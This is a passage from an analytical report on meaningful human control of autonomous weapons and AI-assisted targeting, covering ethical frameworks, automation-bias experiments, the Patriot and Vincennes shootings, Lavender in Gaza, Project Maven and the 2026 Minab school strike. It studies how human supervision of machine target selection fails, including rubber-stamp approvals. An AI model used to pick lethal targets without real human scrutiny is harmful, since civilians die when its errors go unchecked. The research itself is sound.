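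People must also be what the two call *accountability attractors*. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so someone must have enough control over a weapon to have that intent or knowledge when its use breaks the law. The remaining role is *moral agency enactor*, which means that a being capable of moral decisions must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

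The required level depends on what the weapon attacks and for what purpose, where it operates, and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose expressing this as conditional rules. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in sufficiently orderly surroundings, a supervisor with a veto is enough. Levels 1 and 2 apply to everything else until states have agreed on an exception. A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is harder to predict, which favours the higher levels of control.

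The radar munition clearly fails. It is an offensive weapon that loiters, its targets have crews, and nobody confirms them after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a newer version of the Harpy, which can search for up to nine hours, and warn that an enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital in the meantime. They also discuss Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator but cannot loiter. They call it a borderline case but decline to make it an exception, because it selects its own targets.

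They also point out that an earlier Brimstone, which worked only in this autonomous mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. This weakens the claim that armed forces are content with such weapons, though rules of engagement for one campaign may be much stricter than the law.

To satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, the commander would need a munition that sent her a list of the radars it had found and let her choose which to attack. In a desert without civilians, states might agree that her approval of a single proposed target was enough. Her approval would still be necessary, because someone has to check whether the radar's crew has surrendered or been wounded.

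### Why the verdicts differ

Nobody in this debate would object if the commander picked out a truck on a screen, had time to think about it, and could stop the munition until the last moment. The disagreement is about the hour after launch. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether her decision was good given what she knew at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how the whole system would behave in the situations that might arise during that hour, including ones she did not think of. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that anyone can foresee these situations well enough, so they want a person present when they occur.

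This disagreement is partly about facts. Suppose long experience showed that radar crews almost never moved within an hour and that no civilian device ever produced a matching signal. The munition would then come close to meeting the tracking condition even over farmland, and the commander would have better grounds for believing her attack lawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have less reason to require a fail-safe, but they would not change their verdict, because a low error rate does not make the munition's selection of a target a person's moral decision.

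The two accounts also disagree about the desert case. There is no hospital or village nearby, and most of the risk of a mistake is gone, which is enough for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Amoroso and Tamburrini still require an approval because the soldiers in the truck matter too. Strictly speaking, tracking should also cover a crew's surrender, which is a strong reason not to attack, but a munition that recognises only radio signals cannot respond to it. If such surrenders are more than a remote possibility, the munition fails on both accounts, even in the desert.

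More human control may also lead to more deaths. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) imagines a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber brings a person closer to the attack, but the munition may be more accurate and does not endanger a crew. Crootof argues that the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions should set the minimum standard, and that states should reject any definition of control that increases the danger to soldiers and civilians. If the radar commander's only alternative were an artillery barrage across the fields, it would be perverse to prefer the barrage because a person had aimed every gun.

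The argument is strong when those are the only two options, but militaries also choose what to buy, and a radar-hunting munition with a video link may be possible at a higher price. Crootof's floor also doesn't help when a requirement saves some lives but leads to other deaths, as when an approval step prevents strikes on civilians but gives the enemy time to shoot down a helicopter.

### Control without a way to intervene

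A system can in principle satisfy the tracking condition even when no one can intervene. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio and colleagues (2022) state that control rests more on how far the machine's behaviour aligns with the controller's reasons and varies with them than on a causal connection between controller and machine. Engineers might improve the radar munition until it could recognise hospitals, weather radars and surrendering crews, and broke off its dive whenever a strike would be unlawful. If it did so reliably in all the situations it was likely to meet, it would track the relevant reasons for as long as those reasons stayed the same.

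Circumstances can change after launch. Twenty minutes later, the two sides could agree on a ceasefire, or the commander's own troops could capture one of the trucks and keep its radar running. Either would give her a decisive reason to stop, but the munition's sensors would detect nothing unusual, so someone would have to send it a message. Without a communications link, a weapon can respond to reasons that appear in its surroundings and that its designers anticipated, but not to those that arise at headquarters. This limitation hardly matters for a missile that flies for twenty seconds, and matters somewhat for a munition that searches for an hour. A munition that searched for a week without a link could not plausibly satisfy the tracking condition.

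Whether alignment alone amounts to control is also debatable. A neighbour who always happens to do what someone would have wanted is not under that person's control. Tracing partly answers this objection, since the munition, unlike the neighbour, behaves as it does because identifiable people designed and launched it. That seems enough for responsibility, but perhaps not for control in the everyday sense, which usually includes being able to change one's mind.

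### Buttons without control

An operator can also decide on every target and still lack control. Suppose the radar munition had a link that showed an operator a signal type, a map position and a confidence of 94 per cent. The operator has eight seconds to approve or refuse each target, and approves thirty in an afternoon. Formally this is level 3, well above the original munition. Crootof calls a poorly trained and uninformed person in this position a "human rubber stamp" and probably a scapegoat as well.

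A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide and relies on machines too, but the pilot has something to compare the display with. If the supposed enemy is flying where a friendly patrol should be, the pilot can doubt the computer and hold fire. The operator has only the number and nothing to check it against. An approval therefore adds control only if the person would have refused a wrong target. This applies the idea of tracking to the person and the machine together.

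Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a person in the loop may lack information or options, or may not have the psychological capacity to respond properly under the circumstances. More information won't help someone who has no time to read it. Sharkey concludes from experiments on operators' trust in computers, which the next section describes, that no one should use level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it can work for a target that people have already studied, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Their exception is reasonable if the earlier study was thorough, since a person can check for a specific change much faster than they can assess an unfamiliar place.

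### Is the term too vague?

Even a convincing philosophical account of control can make a poor legal rule. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Masoud Zamani argued that meaningful human control has not yet produced a clear and enforceable standard. The requirements that governments listed in 2024 mix legal duties with technical features, such as the ability to change a system's mission. They also take little account of the differences between systems. The person who launched a munition is fairly easy to identify. Software that plans whole operations in place of a headquarters staff puts far more distance between a human decision and a strike. Zamani finds it unclear whether the standard would allow such software.

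Zamani would keep the phrase for the rules governing a weapon, including regular legal reviews and limits set during design, and would not expect it to work as a test in battle. This is more practical, but it leaves out a good deal. A legal review could establish that the radar munition recognises the right signals, but the commander would still have to judge whether an hour over a particular village on a particular day is too long.

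A related complaint is that the term has too many meanings. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the scholar Scott Robbins examined the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately in 2024, and that no definition is generally accepted. Crootof points out that a government might even say that people exercise control when they write the program. People also disagree about whether humans should control the weapon, its selection of targets or the individual attack.

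Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague as "meaningful", since governments would still have to work out what control has to include. In its view, the adjective only indicates that this work remains to be done. That defence was fair when the discussion was new, but it is less persuasive after a decade in which governments have done some of the work and then chosen another phrase.

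Crootof defends the vagueness. States often agree on a general principle first and find out what it means by applying it. The law already forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" and those that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules exclude extreme cases and leave room for argument about the rest. But her own example also shows the drawback. Campaigners said that anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, and the United States answered that mines that switch themselves off were not. The general rule did not settle the dispute, and a ban on anti-personnel mines came only with a separate treaty in 1997.

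The many definitions also overlap more than the complaint suggests. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, combined them into a single framework of awareness, weaponeering (choosing a weapon and its settings to suit the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. These build on one another. If the radar commander learned that a weather station was operating in the area, she could remove similar signals from the munition's library and cut the search to fifteen minutes. She could then predict the result more confidently, and it would be fairer to hold her accountable for it. Most of the writers discussed here would accept that these steps increase her control. But the framework cannot resolve their disagreement over whether enough preparation makes a later decision unnecessary.

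Amoroso and Tamburrini come closest to an enforceable rule. Under their proposal, a weapon that selects its own targets would be illegal unless it appeared on an agreed list of exceptions, so a state could not declare its own level of control sufficient. States that own such weapons would first have to agree to this default. An inspector could then verify that a munition had a radio link and waited for approval, but the hardware would reveal little about whether the operator made an informed decision or approved attacks without scrutiny. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add duties to train operators and to give them "sufficient humanly understandable information", though how much is sufficient would still be open to dispute.

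## How well do people supervise machines that recommend or select targets?

People who are supposed to approve or stop a machine's attacks can fail to prevent its mistakes for several reasons. They may accept its output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. They may lose track of the situation because their job is only to watch. Or they may have too little time to act on their doubts. These failures need different remedies. More time, for example, can help an officer who doubts the machine's output, but not one who never questions it.

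### Accepting the machine's answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

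In the first experiment, 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 online participants did so in 67.3 per cent. They changed their decisions about whether to kill about as often. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below chance, in the second. The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

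The effects are large, but the task was designed to leave people unsure. Those who gave in had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who held out, and someone who is close to guessing has some reason to accept a second opinion. Nobody learned during the session whether they or the robot had been right. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer more to machines than to each other. The participants weren't a military sample, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real targeting procedures.

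Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) was a larger study that did include human advisers. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, that the survey attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst. They switched their answer in 23 per cent of cases. People switched more often for the human when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and more often for the algorithm when it described the adviser as still in training.

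The chance that people switched their answer after advice from the algorithm also varied with their knowledge of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. But switching measures only how far people relied on the advice, which could be right. The average participant also got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had little reason to keep their own answer.

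Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the algorithm's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

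This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military education made the difference. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, and they got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, against the cadets' 77 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading, because only about half the trials contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct recommendations. It presumably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

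People may be more wary when a machine offers moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants with a robot adviser often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following it blindly. People don't always know what influenced them, so these comments are weaker evidence than a count of how often participants changed their answers.

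### Watching without acting

Operators can also lose track of events when a machine does most of the work. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, describes how this happens in *Patriot Wars*. Automation leaves operators with less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. Their attention fades during long uneventful periods. When something goes wrong, they are slower to notice it and need longer to work out what to do. Over the years they also lose skills they rarely use, which has been a significant problem for pilots who depend heavily on automated flight controls.

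In 2004 an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers people very poor at this kind of supervision and is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. Air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but in his experience users think little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" meets this requirement.

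An Army briefing supports part of his account. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports the Army's statement that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". But the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews after the 1991 Gulf War. We therefore can't tell from the Patriot's history how much of the problem comes from monitoring itself and how much from poor preparation.

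### Too little time

Even an alert and suspicious crew can run out of time. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile intercept is too fast and too complex for a person to take part in every step. Reports of very brief target reviews in Gaza, which the next section examines, raise the same concern about decision-support systems.

The experimental evidence is more limited. In the harder rounds of their survey, Horowitz and Kahn cut the time for identifying an aircraft from ten seconds to seven and hid more of the picture. People were then three to four percentage points more likely to switch their answers. They made both changes together and always put the harder rounds last, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. The clearest evidence comes from accidents.

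### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot crews are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq, their main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The transponder that should have identified it to allied radars as friendly had failed without its crew knowing. When the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew checked for a transponder signal, found none and launched a missile, killing both airmen.

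The British inquiry found several causes, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the crew faced only Iraq's. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture and lacked one set of identification codes. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

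Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made the launchers ready. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Nathan White. The launch required a human action, but the person who took that action did not realise it would cause a launch.

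An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot. Hawley considers this unfair and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the operators responsible either.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would raise about as many false alarms as true ones. The board found that largely automatic operation made sense against heavy missile attacks but suited these conditions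 badly. It called for more operator control and for repairs to the identification system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Over the next few minutes, one team in the ship's command centre was busy trying to sink the boats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Others mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

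People made this decision, and the ship's Aegis combat system had given them accurate data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry found that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, while crew members reported that it was descending. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeated the mistake in the Pentagon's first public account, saying the aircraft had been diving outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty established that it had been climbing inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

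Investigators mainly blamed human error under stress, including "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to read evidence as confirming an attack one expects. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, puts more weight on the equipment. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during a battle. In the 1970s, an engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for adding a trend indicator. The computer may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, a crew member who asked about the old number would have received data on the wrong plane.

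Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Ding's account supports only the narrower claim that the altitude data were correct. If the crew misread those data, or asked for the wrong track, they did not reject the machine's advice. The accident is better evidence of how four minutes, a second fight and a poor display can impair people who are formally in full control. Supporters of automation can also cite it as an example of human error, an argument discussed in a later section.

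### What a reviewer adds

How much human review lowers the error rate depends on the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose, as an invented example, that a decision-support system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 20 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 18 of the 900 right ones. This leaves 962 approved targets, 80 of them wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10 per cent to 8.3 per cent. If the reviewer caught 80 of the wrong targets and still rejected 18 right ones, the rate would fall to 2.2 per cent.

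| Review | Wrong targets nominated | Wrong targets caught | Right targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Weak | 100 | 20 | 18 | 80 | 962 | 8.3% |
| Random refusals | 100 | 20 | 180 | 80 | 800 | 10% |
| Strong | 100 | 80 | 18 | 20 | 902 | 2.2% |
| Weak, with better software | 50 | 10 | 19 | 40 | 971 | 4.1% |

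A commander can't judge a review by how often it leads to a refusal. Someone who refuses one in five targets at random turns down 200, far more than the strong reviewer's 98, but doesn't change the error rate among the targets that are approved. To know what the review achieves, somebody has to find out afterwards which targets were wrong, or add known mistakes to the list as a test.

Better software doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong attacks either. In the last row of the table, the software makes half as many mistakes, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only a fifth of them. Twice as many wrong targets get through as with worse software and a strong reviewer. This is a realistic worry, because a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy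 varied. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people.

### Remedies

The West Point result suggests that more training may help. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and showed them how to query its classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He blames short courses and personnel rules that reassign operators before they become proficient. A brief introduction to AI could even make supervision worse if Horowitz and Kahn are right about beginners, though they compared different people and did not train anyone.

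Forcing people to wait would probably have saved the Tornado. The standby rule that followed was also meant to create a pause, but it failed because the officer who ended the pause did not understand what would happen next. A delay helps only if people use it to check something. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which making people think harder reduced their over-reliance on AI. They suggest having operators deliberate before they see the machine's advice. Yet participants in their own experiments had already committed to an answer, and they still abandoned it most of the time when the robot disagreed.

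Telling people how reliable the machine is has had mixed results. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the survey described their adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training, but matched civilians made almost no distinction. The robot's warning that it could make mistakes did not stop people from following it. These experiments used general statements about an adviser, and none tested the effect of telling people which particular targets the software was unsure about, which an officer reviewing a long list would need to know.

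Giving reviewers independent evidence looks more promising. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to verify the output for themselves. The Tornado inquiry also thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. The evidence has to come from a different source, because a reviewer who looks again at the image that misled the software may make the same mistake. Little is known about how well this works for officers who review targets. Kahn and colleagues describe their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

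Some faults are easier to fix in the equipment than in the operator. After the Vincennes inquiry, the Pentagon announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Ding argues that bad designs survive because contractors hear from operators only at the end of development, when changes are too expensive.

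After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force took the more drastic step of barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the invasion, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop, because permission would often have come too late. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

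## What has human approval amounted to in recent wars?

Official inquiries reconstructed the Patriot and Vincennes shootings almost minute by minute. Outsiders know much less about how officers have used decision-support systems in more recent wars. Their evidence is mostly anonymous interviews, leaks from unpublished investigations, casualty counts by outside monitors, and wreckage.

### Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine*. His sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and spoke anonymously. They said Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it listed about 37,000 people as suspected fighters.

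Early in the war, the officers said, the army checked several hundred of these names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had links to the armed groups. From then on it let officers act on the list without looking into why somebody was on it. One officer, who claimed to have had "zero added value as a human", spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, because the groups have no women fighters.

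That check could catch only one kind of mistake. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers, whose communication patterns resembled those of fighters, or people who shared a fighter's name. Most of these people would have been men, so they would have passed the check. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked.

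The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts examined each target independently. A 2023 talk, which *The Guardian* reported soon after Abraham's article, makes the first part of this denial hard to accept. In it, the head of data science in an Israeli intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that starts from known members of Hamas and searches for similar people, though he added that people made the decisions. The talk therefore supports Abraham's account of what the software did, but his account of how carefully people reviewed its results still rests on what the anonymous officers said.

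Later reporting supported another claim by Abraham's sources, that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior fighter. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules but maintained that they were lawful. Such a limit is compatible with the law on proportionality if officers still weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack against its military advantage. An officer who approves a strike only because it falls within the limit has not made that judgment, even if a person signs every order.

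### How Project Maven works

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes its two main parts. The first is computer vision software, trained on large amounts of drone footage and other imagery to mark vehicles, people and other objects in new images. The second is the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, radar, satellite images and text on one display, where staff can find and track targets. Palantir, an American data company, makes this display. It took over as the Pentagon's technology partner after Google withdrew in 2018 following protests.

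Finding an object is a much smaller task than judging whether to attack it. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance equipment was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, three farm labourers were in the vehicle on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

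Maven's part in this strike became public only in 2026, in journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to decide, in the middle of a raid, whether the people in it posed a threat. The public record does not show what information the commander had.

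### Somalia before and after Maven

Manson reports that Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. US forces there had been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, later compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it, and published the results with The Intercept in November 2026. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

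| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from there being more strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest came from more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to both, because the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets faster, and software that misidentified people could make each strike more dangerous. Manson reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, although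 she doesn't give figures for Somalia.

But a before-and-after comparison can isolate Maven's effect only if nothing else important changed. In spring 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required American forces to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use more private contractors. Strikes were already increasing that spring, months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore includes most of a year under the new policy and doesn't show what the old rules would have produced.

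The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so the software might have been involved in nearly all of the 153 or in only a few. Estimating its effect would require comparing strikes made with and without it, under the same rules and in similar places, and only the Pentagon has the records to do this.

The casualty counts are disputed too. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that the US military had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139 since 2007. Airwars now counts at least 104 in the four years around Maven's arrival alone, so it must have added or reassessed incidents. Hiiraan Online warns that Airwars' broad criteria can attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. Such errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common in one period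 than the other.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence for supporters' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is fair but limited, because civilian deaths could still have risen if Maven made each strike a little safer while the new rules made each strike much more dangerous. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Because of secrecy, critics can't show that Maven caused harm, and no one can verify Palantir's claim.

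### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

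President Trump suggested that Iran might be to blame, but within two weeks a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. People briefed on it told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command, which ran the operation, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. An American analyst had noticed and recorded in 2019 that the site had changed, but according to The Decoder, the analyst used a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

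The role of AI is less clear. In September Bloomberg described an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's report under a headline that goes beyond it. The review attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, American officials said that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

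CNN's sources had given a different account in July. Three of them said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored these for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If staff took the absence of warnings in Maven as a sign that the data were sound, they made a mistake typical of automation bias. If they saw warnings and went ahead, they trusted the software too little or were in too much of a hurry to care. Both may have happened, with different people or different programs. Training staff in what the software doesn't check might prevent the first mistake, but the second can be prevented only if commanders accept delays.

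The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of the reported findings shows that the school was among them, and the old database entry is enough to explain the error. Intelligence agencies made such errors long before they had this software. In 1999, flawed intelligence led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, according to TRT World. The CIA's director later told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". AI may still have made the error at Minab more likely, because staff who must deal with hundreds of suggestions a day have less time to question any one entry.

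The American military confirmed that it had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war. According to an aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command insisted that people had approved the strike. That is probably true, but it does not answer the critics' question. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. If so, the people who approved the target shared that duty, and their presence in the loop did not fulfil it.

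Investigators from outside Central Command submitted their findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 20 September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

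### The hearing of 16 September 2026

The strike was part of the background to a hearing before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing's official page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists Abraham's Lavender article among the documents submitted for the record.

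A bipartisan House bill introduced in July had already proposed more than human approval. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, and commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

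The second requirement would give reviewers independent evidence, but it might not have saved the school. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data did not come from AI, as far as anyone has reported, and a commander who checked them would have found the building listed as a military site. A recent satellite photograph would have shown the mistake, so a rule of this kind works only if the second source is current as well as independent.

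### Drones that finish an attack and drones that choose a target

In Ukraine, the pressure for autonomy comes largely from jamming, which often cuts the radio link between a small drone and its pilot just before impact. The usual solution is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and onboard software finishes the approach if the link fails.

Such a drone is only semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the target. The pilot gives up the ability to stop the attack, and the software may lose the target and follow something similar. However, the period without control is short, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Using such a drone is much closer to firing an ordinary guided missile than to sending out a munition that spends an hour searching for a target.

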